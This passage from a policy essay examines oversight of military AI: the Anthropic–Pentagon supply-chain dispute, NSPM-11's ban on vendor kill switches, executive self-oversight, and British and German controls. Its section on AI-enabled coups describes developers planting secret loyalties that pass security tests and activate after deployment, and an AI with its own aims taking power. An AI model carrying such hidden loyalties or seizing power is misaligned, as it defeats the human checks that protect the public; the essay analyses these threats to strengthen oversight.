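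The judges in Washington gave the government more latitude. In April they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. In September she joined Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion, which found "ample support" for the designation (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Katsas reasoned that the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

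The two rulings can both stand because they interpret different statutes, but they require very different evidence. Lin looked for signs that Anthropic would sabotage its product and found none. In its request for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the appeals court's ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without requiring any evidence of "hostility or bad motive".

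The majority's position has some merit, since a secretary who had to prove malice might get the proof only when a system failed in battle, and judges know little about wartime supply. Its weakness is that every large language model is unpredictable. If unpredictability and a loss of trust are enough, a secretary could exclude OpenAI or Google on the same grounds after a dispute with either company. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

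Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. No court has backed the wider boycott, and the Pentagon's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth to order one.

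### What the other firms accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The agreement allows "all lawful purposes", nearly the same wording Anthropic had rejected, so OpenAI relies on its own filters to enforce its red lines.

Anthropic's terms forbade two uses, but the company had no way to see whether the Pentagon was complying. OpenAI can block some requests, but its contract permits any lawful use. In an internal memo that leaked to the press, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". OpenAI was a rival that had just taken his customer, so his opinion deserves less weight. Still, OpenAI's protection depends on the Pentagon tolerating a filter that blocks lawful requests, and outsiders don't know whether it would.

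The wording of Google's classified agreement reportedly came close to Anthropic's two limits. But on weapons it calls only for "appropriate" human supervision, the same vague word the Directive uses. Google can't veto a decision, so the Pentagon will decide what "appropriate" means.

By May, eight companies had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, though some of their employees disagreed with them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists a brief supporting Anthropic that people at OpenAI and Google signed in a personal capacity. Lin's order cites 38 people from the industry who feared that punishing Anthropic would discourage engineers from discussing how AI might go catastrophically wrong. If they are right, the Pentagon is now less likely to get warnings about the models from the people who know them best.

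### The vendor clauses in NSPM-11

In June, Trump's national security memorandum on AI, NSPM-11, set rules for all such suppliers. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. The Council on Foreign Relations sums this up as a ban on "kill switches", punishable by loss of the contract.

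The clause covers what a company is able to do, even if it never does it. It is an odd fit for the dispute that preceded it, because Anthropic couldn't interfere with Claude on the Pentagon's networks and so already complied in that respect. OpenAI runs the filters around its models, and a stricter filter might well "degrade" the system for a unit whose requests it starts to block. OpenAI's claim to "full discretion" over those filters looks hard to reconcile with the memorandum, unless the Pentagon approves each important change.

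The memorandum doesn't mention usage policies. A promise not to use a model for surveillance doesn't disable anything, so an ordinary reader would think such promises are still allowed. But a government lawyer could argue that a firm with an enforceable right to object can "prevent use".

The White House memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. This applies to subcontractors too. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, which they must report within 30 days to two of the president's assistants. The memorandum doesn't require them to tell Congress. It also doesn't give the company a hearing or specify how many incidents make a pattern. Because the policy includes making the newest models available "without delay", an agency might count a company's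 repeated refusals to sell as part of the pattern.

### Refusing, limiting and interfering

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Whether the accusation is fair depends on which of three things a company does.

A company can refuse to sell to the armed forces, as Google roughly did when it let its Maven contract lapse. The armed forces then still have what they had before and can go to a competitor.

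A company can sell AI to the Pentagon under a contract that limits its use. The Pentagon reads the limits before it signs, and can negotiate, plan around them or decline the deal. If it signs, it has agreed to the limits, and the company is not overruling anyone by expecting it to follow them.

A company can also interfere with a system in use, by switching it off or secretly changing it. Troops may be relying on the system, with no time to find another. Ukraine's loss of Starlink around Kherson is the clearest example. This is the conduct that deserves to be called a veto, and NSPM-11 is right to forbid it.

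Anthropic limited the Pentagon's use of Claude by contract and offered to stop selling to it. Lin found no evidence that the company had interfered, tried to or planned to. The Pentagon's best evidence is Michael's declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Michael also cited an executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though the company took no action and Amodei later confirmed that it had no objection.

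If Michael's account of the meeting is accurate, Anthropic made a bad offer. An officer facing an attack should not have to call a software company and argue for permission. The executive who took the call would know almost nothing about the situation and would not be accountable to voters. A flat prohibition would be stricter, but the officer would know about it beforehand and could have another tool ready. The contract should specify any exceptions and the circumstances in which a named commander may invoke them.

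Even a sensible contract can let a supplier interfere with military operations. If the contract allows the supplier to end the service for any breach, and one unit breaks a limit during a battle, the supplier could cut off every other user of the model, including those who have done nothing wrong. A better contract would require the supplier to keep the service running until the operation ends and then take its complaint to an arbitrator.

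### Elected government and lawful use

Trump wrote that decisions about how to fight belong to "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF and the tremendous leaders I appoint". The principle is a good one, though crudely put, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. On Feaver's account of civilian control, elected leaders are entitled to make even the wrong decision, and a supplier that overrides them because it is wiser still takes authority that belongs to the public.

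A headquarters that uses eight models also can't easily follow eight sets of rules, each with its own definition of "autonomous". Lawfare criticized what Hegseth did but accepted that, from the government's perspective, Claude raised real concerns about the vendor's reliability.

But this argument justifies much less than what the Pentagon did. The Pentagon's right to decide how to fight doesn't entitle it to any particular company's product. If a supplier's terms are unacceptable, the remedy is to buy from someone else, which Hegseth said he could easily do. Amodei himself had written that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

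A promise by the Pentagon to do only what is lawful also constrains it less than it seems to. The Pentagon's own lawyers normally decide whether a use is lawful, often in secret, and it can rewrite its own rules, such as Directive 3000.09, without outside approval.

NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose. The dispute still mattered because someone has to interpret the limits. For example, does Claude take part in "lethal autonomous warfare" if it plans the route of a drone that picks its own targets, or if it only translates a spoken order for the swarm? The Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic would interpret the limits broadly, while Anthropic had reason to fear that the Pentagon would hardly consider such questions.

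### A maker's reasons to refuse

Anthropic's two limits rest on different arguments, and the argument for the limit on weapons is stronger. A company that trains a model usually knows more than its customers about how the model fails. It can state those limits without claiming control over the military, just as a manufacturer of climbing rope can state that a rope won't hold more than 200 kilograms without claiming control over mountaineering. The Pentagon should want suppliers to be this frank, because otherwise it would find the weak points in combat.

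A claim about reliability can be tested, though, and it goes out of date. The Pentagon might run 10,000 trials and find that a newer model mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one less often than soldiers do. That would greatly weaken the case for the limit, and a company that kept it anyway would be doing so for some reason other than reliability. Anthropic did give another reason, quoted in Lin's order, which was that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Anthropic is entitled to those values, but it can't claim technical authority for them.

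A limit tied to evidence would therefore be better. The contract could state the highest error rate at which the supplier will support a use, and an independent tester could measure the system's actual error rate. Both sides would have to accept the result.

The surveillance limit is about law rather than performance. If an agency may lawfully look at a hundred scattered records about a person, and an analyst needs an hour to turn them into a profile, the analyst can profile eight people in a working day. A model that takes one second per person can profile 86,400 in 24 hours under the same law. Lawmakers who assumed such profiling would stay rare because it took analysts so long never had to decide whether to allow it for everyone.

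This is a persuasive account of why the law needs changing, but it doesn't make Anthropic the right body to change it. The company has no more authority than any citizen to decide how much surveillance Americans should accept, and plenty of people would set a different limit. It does have the right not to take part, and its refusal doesn't impose its limit on the government as long as other companies can supply the technology.

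This argument would weaken if only one company made a model good enough for an essential task, because its refusal would in effect set national policy. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests he thought Claude might be hard to replace, but his remark about "many other vendors" suggests otherwise. The eight agreements in May make a monopoly look unlikely for now.

### The law that Congress had not written

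A third view is that Congress, not Anthropic or the Pentagon, should have set these limits. The Center for American Progress and Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, both want Congress to legislate.

The litigation supports them. Judges spent six months interpreting what Congress meant by "supply chain risk" in laws about sabotage and procurement. They had no statute to apply on whether a language model may select targets, or how many Americans an agency may profile with one. Even if Anthropic won completely in court, it would have only the right to compete for contracts, and the ruling would not limit what the winning contractor may do.

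The 2010 law also gives Congress an opportunity to question a designation by requiring the secretary to explain it to congressional committees. Lin notes that Congress did not ask for more information when Hegseth's letters left out the explanation.

A defender of the Pentagon could reply that Congress did decide to leave the choice to the executive, since it knew about Directive 3000.09, required reports on it, and chose not to forbid autonomous weapons. That fairly describes current law, but it is less convincing as evidence of what legislators wanted, because few of them had ever voted on the question. The bills that followed in June and later would at least make them vote.

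A statute would also have changed the negotiation. If it had banned a use, the term "any lawful use" would have excluded that use, and Anthropic could have signed. If it had permitted the use under stated conditions, Anthropic could still have declined to sell, but it could no longer have argued that the law did not address the matter.

### If firms alone held oversight

If the Pentagon had given in and suppliers' terms had become the main check on military AI, the limits, and the protection they gave people in the path of a strike, would depend on which company won the contract. A targeting cell that used Claude could not do what the cell next door did with another model, although both worked for the same general under the same law.

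Limits set by a company would also change whenever the company changed. Google left Project Maven after its staff protested, but eight years later it was supplying classified networks. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations. It could quickly drop the rest under a new owner or chief executive, or after a bad year, and the public might not find out if the terms were secret.

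Competition is the greatest weakness of company refusals as a check, because a refusal stops the armed forces only if every capable supplier refuses. Suppose that each of eight companies has an 80% chance of turning down some use, and that they decide independently. The chance that all eight turn it down is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Even at 90% each, it is 43%. In practice the chance may be lower, because a company that sees a rival lose a $200 million agreement will be more reluctant to refuse. The companies could make a unanimous refusal more likely by agreeing on common limits, but then a few unelected executives really would be making national policy together.

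Firms would also sometimes be too strict. If suppliers had the final say, any of them could do what Musk reportedly did around Kherson, even if its reasons were sincere.

Anthropic's refusal forced the Pentagon to argue in public for a power it would otherwise have gained through little-noticed contract terms, and gave Congress a reason to start writing rules. But the refusal did not keep AI out of any weapon, because the Pentagon had another supplier the same day.

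## What goes wrong when the executive oversees itself

If companies shouldn't have the last word on how an army uses AI, the obvious alternative is an elected president, acting through the defence secretary and the officers below. Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument for a single executive in *Federalist* No. 70 (1788). He thought one person would act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch", while a committee would tend to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility" because its members could blame each other.

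### The case for one chain of command

NSPM-11, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, applies this argument to AI. It attributes public trust in the armed forces to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with the democratic process. Michael Horowitz, who served in the Biden administration, supports the principle. He points out in a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations that experts from both parties have long argued for a human chain of command and accountability from the public through the president to the soldier.

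Sharing authority also blocks and delays good systems more than it might seem. Suppose five independent bodies must each approve a drone defence that works, and each makes the right decision 90% of the time. The chance that all five approve is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so troops would go without about two in five good systems. If the bodies review it one after another and each takes a week, a base under attack waits five weeks.

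Secrecy is another reason to limit oversight to a few people. An enemy who learned that a targeting model does badly in snow would move its tanks in snow. Voters can also remove a president, but not a judge or an auditor.

These are good reasons for the president to command, but weaker reasons for the president's own staff to be the only people who check what happened afterwards. Hamilton himself relied on the public's ability to discover misconduct, which he thought was easier when one person was responsible. Voters can't punish anyone for a faulty model they never hear about, and a second-term president won't face them again. An auditor who reads last month's logs also doesn't delay decisions the way requiring five approvals would.

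### Rules that the executive can rewrite

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. Whoever holds that post can now waive the Directive's review of autonomous weapons. Presidents have similar freedom to undo AI policy. Joe Biden signed the previous national security memorandum on AI in October 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, and Trump needed only his own signature to rescind it 20 months later. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argues that policy shifted decisively from putting caution first to putting speed first, while Horowitz finds more continuity than change.

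NSPM-11 also states that it creates no right enforceable in court. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objects that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. That is a little harsh, because the text forbids unlawful surveillance. But someone an agency tracked in violation of the memorandum would have to find another law to sue under.

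Testing has moved closer to the people who want the systems. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, explains in the same Council on Foreign Relations article that Biden's policy sent the newest models to a civilian standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, for voluntary testing. The new policy brings testing in-house, and the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence must submit their test methods for review by two of the president's own officials. The change is smaller than it sounds because the standards body also belongs to the executive, although it had no weapons to field.

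When the executive oversees itself, the people a rule restricts can loosen it without outsiders finding out. Revising a rule isn't an abuse in itself, and leaving one unrevised for ten years could also be dangerous. In late September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's guidance on counter-drone weapons gave a deputy general counsel a role in coordinating reviews before fielding. A "corrected copy" dated 5 November removed that role and sent completed legal reviews through the legal adviser of the task force that coordinates counter-drone purchases. The public knows about the change only because a reporter, Vincent, saw the new copy. Vincent asked the Pentagon what had prompted the change and got no immediate answer. It may have been a clerical correction. In the same memo, Hegseth wrote that protection against drones "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions", a term that describes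 every rule the Pentagon makes for itself.

Timing can also weaken outside checks. According to Vincent, the planners of the Autonomous Warfare Command were due to send guidance to the armed forces by 4 December, almost four weeks before their deadline for consulting Congress. Congress may well approve, since a Senate committee proposed a four-star command for robot warfare in June (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). But legislators have less influence over a plan the forces have already begun to carry out.

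Feaver's arithmetic suggests that better internal monitoring wouldn't solve this. A defence secretary can read every log, so detection may be almost certain. But detection deters people only if punishment is likely to follow, and punishing a failure may expose the secretary's own decision to approve the system.

### The double black box

An honest executive can fail too. *The Double Black Box* (2025), by Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has worked as a White House lawyer, explains one reason. Most national security decisions are already a black box to the public because so much about them is classified. AI puts a second black box inside the first, because AI systems can make decisions in ways that are opaque "even to their creators", as Lawfare puts it.

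Suppose software scores how likely each man in a city is to be a fighter, and it has learned that fighters often change phones. It gives a high score to a man who repairs phones for a living. The analyst sees a score of 0.91 with no explanation. A military lawyer asks for one, but the engineers can't give it. The man's family can't ask because the system is secret.

Without the secrecy, a journalist might notice how many phone repairers had died, even without understanding the model. The lawyer could find the fault without a journalist's help if the model were easy to understand. When the system is both secret and hard to understand, the error could continue for months. This weakens the argument for secrecy, which assumes that insiders understand what they are keeping from everyone else.

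Patel (2025) notes in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* that agencies do most of this work in classified settings. Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle to oversight than the difficulty of explaining a model's errors. An inspector who doesn't know why a model errs can still give it 1,000 cases with known answers and count the mistakes. Managers already test human analysts, who can't fully explain their hunches either. But the inspector needs access to the model, and outsiders need to hear the result. The Pentagon's silence about its weapons reviews makes it unlikely that they will.

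In October 2026 the Pentagon announced a pilot programme that will use AI to manage classified information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). According to the memo behind it, outdated procedures have caused "dysfunction". Software might release old records faster than overworked staff do. But if it wrongly classified 2% of a million documents, the public would lose access to 20,000 of them, perhaps including reports of another model's mistakes. The Pentagon could check the software by having trained staff re-mark a random sample of documents and publishing how often they disagreed with it.

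### Why a coup needs soldiers

An executive may also knowingly give unlawful orders, and the greatest danger is that it will do so at home. Until now, carrying out such orders has required many people.

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) treats military coups as coordination problems. Plotters seldom command enough troops to defeat the rest of the army. Instead, they seize a broadcasting station and try to convince other officers that they have already won, because most officers want to be on the winning side and avoid fighting each other. A coup fails when enough soldiers expect the others not to go along.

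Soldiers can protect an elected government by refusing to join a coup. In April 1961, four French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. Conscripts heard de Gaulle's appeal on transistor radios, many refused to follow the generals, and the revolt collapsed within days.

Checks on executive power can protect a country from its elected leader. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough members got into the building to hold a vote, and they voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Yoon was the lawful commander-in-chief, and his orders came down an unbroken chain of command.

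### What changes when software does the work

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, also begins with coups that don't involve AI in an interview with Filan (2025), in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The full argument, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, set out, goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who seizes power unlawfully needs many people to fight, guard, administer and keep quiet.
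2. Those people can refuse, stall or warn others, so they hold a kind of veto.
3. Sufficiently capable AI could do their jobs.
4. Whoever controls the AI could make it loyal to one person or a small group.
5. That group could then seize power without the people who would have refused, even in an established democracy.

The fourth step could happen in several ways. A head of government could openly replace staff with systems that obey only the head of government. A developer could build a secret loyalty into a system that passes security tests and takes effect after an army has deployed it. Or a few officials could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion or cyberattacks that nobody else can match.

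Open loyalty is the kind most relevant to executive oversight, because it could look like good discipline. A military AI system that obeys every order from its chain of command will also obey every order from the person at the top, and the executive's own lawyers would usually decide whether those orders were lawful.

Someone is more likely to refuse an unlawful order or warn others about it when many people are needed to carry it out. Suppose an order to surround a parliament needs 300 soldiers, and each has only a 1% chance of refusing or warning someone. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If ten people with drones can do the job, that chance rises to about 90%. Real soldiers watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent, and one refusal may set off many others or none.

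The threat could arrive at home before it arrives abroad. A force that can't defeat a foreign army could still block a few streets, follow the organisers of a protest and keep legislators out of a building. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, speaking to NOTUS about wartime targeting, said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Her point applies at least as well to decisions about a crowd outside a parliament.

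### Objections

Soldiers' refusal to follow orders is an unreliable check on a government, because soldiers often obey and those who refuse can be replaced. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the Chinese army's 38th Group Army into Beijing against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. The army replaced him and later imprisoned him, and the 38th took part in the killings under other officers. The check is still worth keeping even though it sometimes fails. Refusal delays a government and may warn the public, and a leader who can't be sure of the army may never give the order.

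Today's forces also still need many people. Drones need mechanics, fuel and staff who know where to send them, and the new American command isn't due to begin operating until October 2027. Davidson and colleagues are writing about future AI that is more broadly capable than people, and nothing in the wars of 2026 shows that a president could stage a coup with today's systems. But a leader wouldn't have to replace everyone. If software took over the jobs of those most likely to object, such as the analysts and junior officers who would see the whole plan, a loyal minority could do the rest. People would gradually lose the ability to block a coup by refusing to take part, and nobody would announce when it was gone.

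Using AI to seize power is also dangerous for the plotters. A commenter on the *AI-enabled coups* report argues that they would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it. A system with its own aims might then take power for itself. This risk ought to deter a careful leader, but leaders who attempt coups may not be careful.

The obvious remedy is to build systems that can refuse orders, but it faces the most difficult objection, which is that unelected people would write the rules for refusal. Those rules could also misfire. Suppose a mob attacks a parliament and the president lawfully sends drones to protect it. A model trained to stop military operations against parliaments might stop the drones. In a disputed election, it might also have to judge who the president is. Soldiers can be court-martialed for refusing wrongly, but a faulty refusal in software could disable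 every copy of the system at once.

### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it needs to work | Who could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that put the law above orders | A short list of plainly unlawful acts, and outside testers | Anyone who can retrain or replace the model |
| Authorisation by several people | Key holders whom the president can't dismiss | Officials who appoint compliant key holders, or engineers who bypass the lock |
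| Records that outsiders can inspect | Copies held outside the department, and people cleared to read them | Whoever decides what to log or classify |
| Separate rules for domestic use | A statute that covers every agency, and courts that act quickly | A president who invokes an emergency exception, or a compliant Congress |

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI agents that refuse to break certain important laws even when the people they work for order it, to avoid creating "AI henchmen" that would do anything for their masters. But a system that accepted any opinion from the president's lawyers would be no check on the president, while one that rejected their opinions would put software above the government's legal advisers.

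A compromise could be modeled on military law, which requires American soldiers to presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal. Under a similarly narrow standard, software would refuse to fire on unarmed legislators and leave disputed questions to people. It should also send an alert outside the chain of command when it refuses, so that a person can review the decision. NSPM-11 is compatible with this because it requires AI to operate "in accordance with applicable laws". But it also requires AI to be "steerable", and whoever can steer a model may be able to train out its refusals, including those the vendor built in. Independent testers would therefore have to check the installed copy after every update.

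Requiring several people to authorise an operation avoids relying on software to interpret the law, but it works badly if they all have the same boss. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, his deputy also refused, and the third official in line carried out the order. For domestic operations, at least one of the people who must give authorisation should therefore be outside the executive, such as a judge. Davidson and colleagues also recommend buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This would help against secret loyalties built into the AI, since one corrupt developer couldn't reach every system, but it wouldn't stop a president who lawfully commands them all.

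Records don't stop an order, but they make it harder to deny that the order was given. An agency could calculate a short digital fingerprint of each day's log and give it to a court or a congressional committee. The fingerprint reveals none of the log's contents, but if anyone later changed even one word of the log, the fingerprint would no longer match. This protects only what someone logged, and an outsider must eventually be able to open the log. Inspectors inside the executive are also vulnerable to dismissal, as when Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

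Allied governments have some leverage that the Pentagon can't waive. Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter to Hegseth that an incident with a hastily fielded system could lead other countries to restrict American bases or flights. An ally could also make access to records a condition of hosting such systems, which would protect its own people but do little for Americans.

Domestic use needs its own rules because the people at risk include the voters and legislators who are supposed to hold the executive accountable. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally prohibits American armed forces from enforcing civilian law unless Congress or the Constitution allows it. The Insurrection Act is a broad exception that leaves most of the judgment to the president. The Senate's draft defence bill would ban the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the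 United States, according to NOTUS.

A government could get round such rules by lending the same software to a police or border agency, so the law should apply to the system and its use, whoever operates it. The law could also require coded locks like those on nuclear weapons. The president could deploy autonomous systems at home immediately in an emergency, but their authorisation would expire after 48 hours unless a judge or both chambers of Congress renewed it. This looks like the most promising of the remedies because it preserves speed and doesn't depend on a model applying constitutional law correctly. However, the expiry date wouldn't constrain the executive if its own engineers could issue a new code.

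### Warning signs

Outsiders can often see that the rules have changed even when they can't read the new ones. It would be a bad sign if the updated Directive became largely secret, or if a new version moved testing or legal review to the office responsible for fielding the weapon. Security concerns or a routine reorganisation could explain either change, so a committee should ask who made the last such decision and who will make the next one.

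Dismissals are more telling when their timing is suspicious. If a general counsel or commander holds up a request for weeks and loses the job, and a successor approves it within days, someone outside the department should review the case. An outsider should also investigate if auditors receive an older model than the one the troops use, or if officials punish a supplier for objecting, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

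When a government uses military AI at home, inspectors could record how many people must take part before a system can follow a person, block a road or use force, and compare the figure each year. A fall from 300 to ten may improve efficiency, but if the government hasn't added anyone outside the executive who can say no, it also leaves 290 fewer people who could object.

The earliest warning may appear in contracts. Officials might ask a supplier to build a model that takes orders only from one named office, or to remove a model's refusals to carry out plainly unlawful acts. The second request could have an innocent reason if the refusals kept blocking lawful orders, but officials should then be able to show the blocked orders to an independent tester.

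## How other countries divide the authority

A British prime minister who loses the confidence of the House of Commons must resign or call an election, while an American president who loses the support of Congress can still command the armed forces until the term ends. Such differences affect who can usefully oversee military AI. The table shows how four other countries formally divide this authority.

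| Country | Who can refuse to field a system | Who, above the commander on the spot, can stop it in use | Who learns of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Defence officials, and ministers in exceptional cases | Senior officers and ministers | The ministry, then Parliament as far as ministers choose |
| Germany | The defence minister, and a Bundestag committee for large contracts | The minister, or the Bundestag by ending the whole deployment | The ministry, the Bundestag's defence committee and its commissioner for the armed forces |
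| Israel | The army and the defence ministry | The general staff and the cabinet, and in principle the High Court | The army's investigators and lawyers, and a Knesset committee behind closed doors |
| China | The Communist Party's Central Military Commission | The same commission | Party and military inspectors |

### Britain's rules inside the ministry

The main British text is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936. It covers much more than Directive 3000.09 does, including targeting software and language models for personnel work. Project teams rate the ethical risk of each use, and the rating determines who must approve it. The highest risks need approval from the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases from ministers. Committees that oversee requirements and investment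 approve the next level. The organisation that wants the system, such as the Army, can approve moderate and minor risks itself.

The weak point is that teams rate the "residual" risk, meaning the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. Suppose errors in a targeting tool could kill civilians, but the Army plans to have a second analyst check each recommendation. The team counts on that check and rates the risk as moderate, so the Army approves its own tool. If the analyst then gets only twenty seconds per target, the safeguard has failed, and the decision should have gone to someone more senior. JSP 936 singles out AI that applies force for "special attention", but the level of risk again determines whether such a project goes to the ministry's central AI policy unit.

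If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must withdraw it until someone "at the appropriate level" has reviewed it. However, the policy doesn't specify who orders the withdrawal.

Each defence organisation also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations with such an officer, from the Royal Navy to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. These officers make sure that processes exist and submit yearly statements backed by evidence. They don't certify systems or control their deployment, and the report calls the role "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". JSP 936 gives them a larger role in two cases. When their organisation receives a system from another, they must accept the risk of using it, and when it wants foreign AI, they must be satisfied that the AI meets British policy. An officer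 who isn't satisfied presumably has to refuse, without any staff of testers to support the refusal.

The yearly statements go to the second permanent secretary, who also approves the riskiest uses. That official also chaired the ministry's panel of outside ethics advisers, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024). An advantage is that the person who decides hears critics directly, including a founder of the campaign group Article 36. But one unelected person then takes the advice, makes the decision and receives the reports on how it turned out.

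### What Parliament asked for

In December 2023, a UK House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, a report on AI in weapon systems. It asked the government to define autonomous weapons, publish yearly spending on military AI, and show Parliament how it reviews the legality of weapons that keep learning after deployment. It also asked for enough information and parliamentary time to examine the policy. *Aspiration vs reality*, the committee's summary, called for a larger role for Parliament in decisions about these weapons.

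The government answered two months later in the Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024). It declined to adopt a definition because campaigners might use one as the starting point for a ban. It also objected that the committee's definition was based on what a weapon could do, so it might cover a system that British forces never allowed to act alone. Ministers said separating out AI spending would be like pricing the AI in a smartphone, though the ministry was looking for a way to give a better picture. They promised Parliament "suitable information" about secret programmes through "appropriate mechanisms".

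The objection about capability is reasonable, since terms like "in the loop" have the same problem with drones that can operate in several modes. But a legislature can't count weapons without categories. If a member of Parliament asks how many autonomous weapons Britain owns, a minister can truthfully reply that the government has no such category. The ministry also decides what information is suitable.

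British legislators can't make up for this with formal powers over particular decisions. The government doesn't legally need their consent to use force. In 2013 David Cameron asked the Commons to support strikes on Syria, lost by 285 votes to 272 and didn't go ahead. In 2018 Theresa May ordered strikes there without asking first. Parliament votes on defence spending in broad totals and doesn't approve individual weapons. Its main power is to remove the government, but that is far too severe a penalty for a faulty targeting tool, and the governing party's members will rarely vote for it.

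### Britain since the reply

Lord Lisvane, who had chaired the committee, opened a debate on its report in April 2024 (Hansard, *Friday 19th April 2024*, 2024). JSP 936 followed in November, and its cover note described much of it as an "aiming point". A year later the ministry still judged its work on responsible AI to be "at a formative stage".

Britain's Ministry of Defence has been building the Digital Targeting Web, a network to connect sensors, headquarters and weapons. Its *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) tells designers to "assume automation; prove trust" and asks for audit trails that nobody can alter. In a hypothetical example from POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, a warship shoots down some of the drones approaching a British base. Others get past, and the data passes automatically to a headquarters, where human "deciders" confirm the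 threat.

The network is meant to improve continuously, which fits poorly with approvals granted to projects. JSP 936 calls for a new risk assessment when a material change suggests a different level of risk, so someone has to judge whether each update is such a change. Authority may also move down the ranks. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, recommends changing how armies delegate authority so they can target faster while keeping legal safeguards.

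Outsiders still struggle to find out what AI the British armed forces use. Drone Wars, the campaign group that published *Killing By Code*, believes its list of British military AI programmes is the first published. The ministry's own knowledge also has gaps. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify what AI writes for them. This gap concerns policy papers rather than weapons, and JSP 936 exempts low-risk use of common office software. But JSP 936 also requires staff to label documents made with AI, and without central tracking the ministry can't easily tell whether they do.

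Britain also depends on another government's technology. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, describe worries in Westminster about an American "kill switch" and call for mandatory testing and more openness. Tinline (2026), in *UK’s armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, argues that Britain can develop its own military AI without giving up the alliance. A British minister can always order troops to stop using an American system, but may be unable to keep it running if Washington or the supplier withdraws it.

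### Germany's vote before deployment

German legislators have formal powers over military deployments that British legislators lack. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the Bundestag's consent for armed deployments, normally in advance. Under the Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005, the government's request must state the mission, area, duration, cost, maximum number of soldiers and capabilities of the force. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but can't amend it. In an emergency, the government may deploy forces first and seek consent afterwards. The Bundestag can withdraw its consent, which obliges the government to bring the force home.

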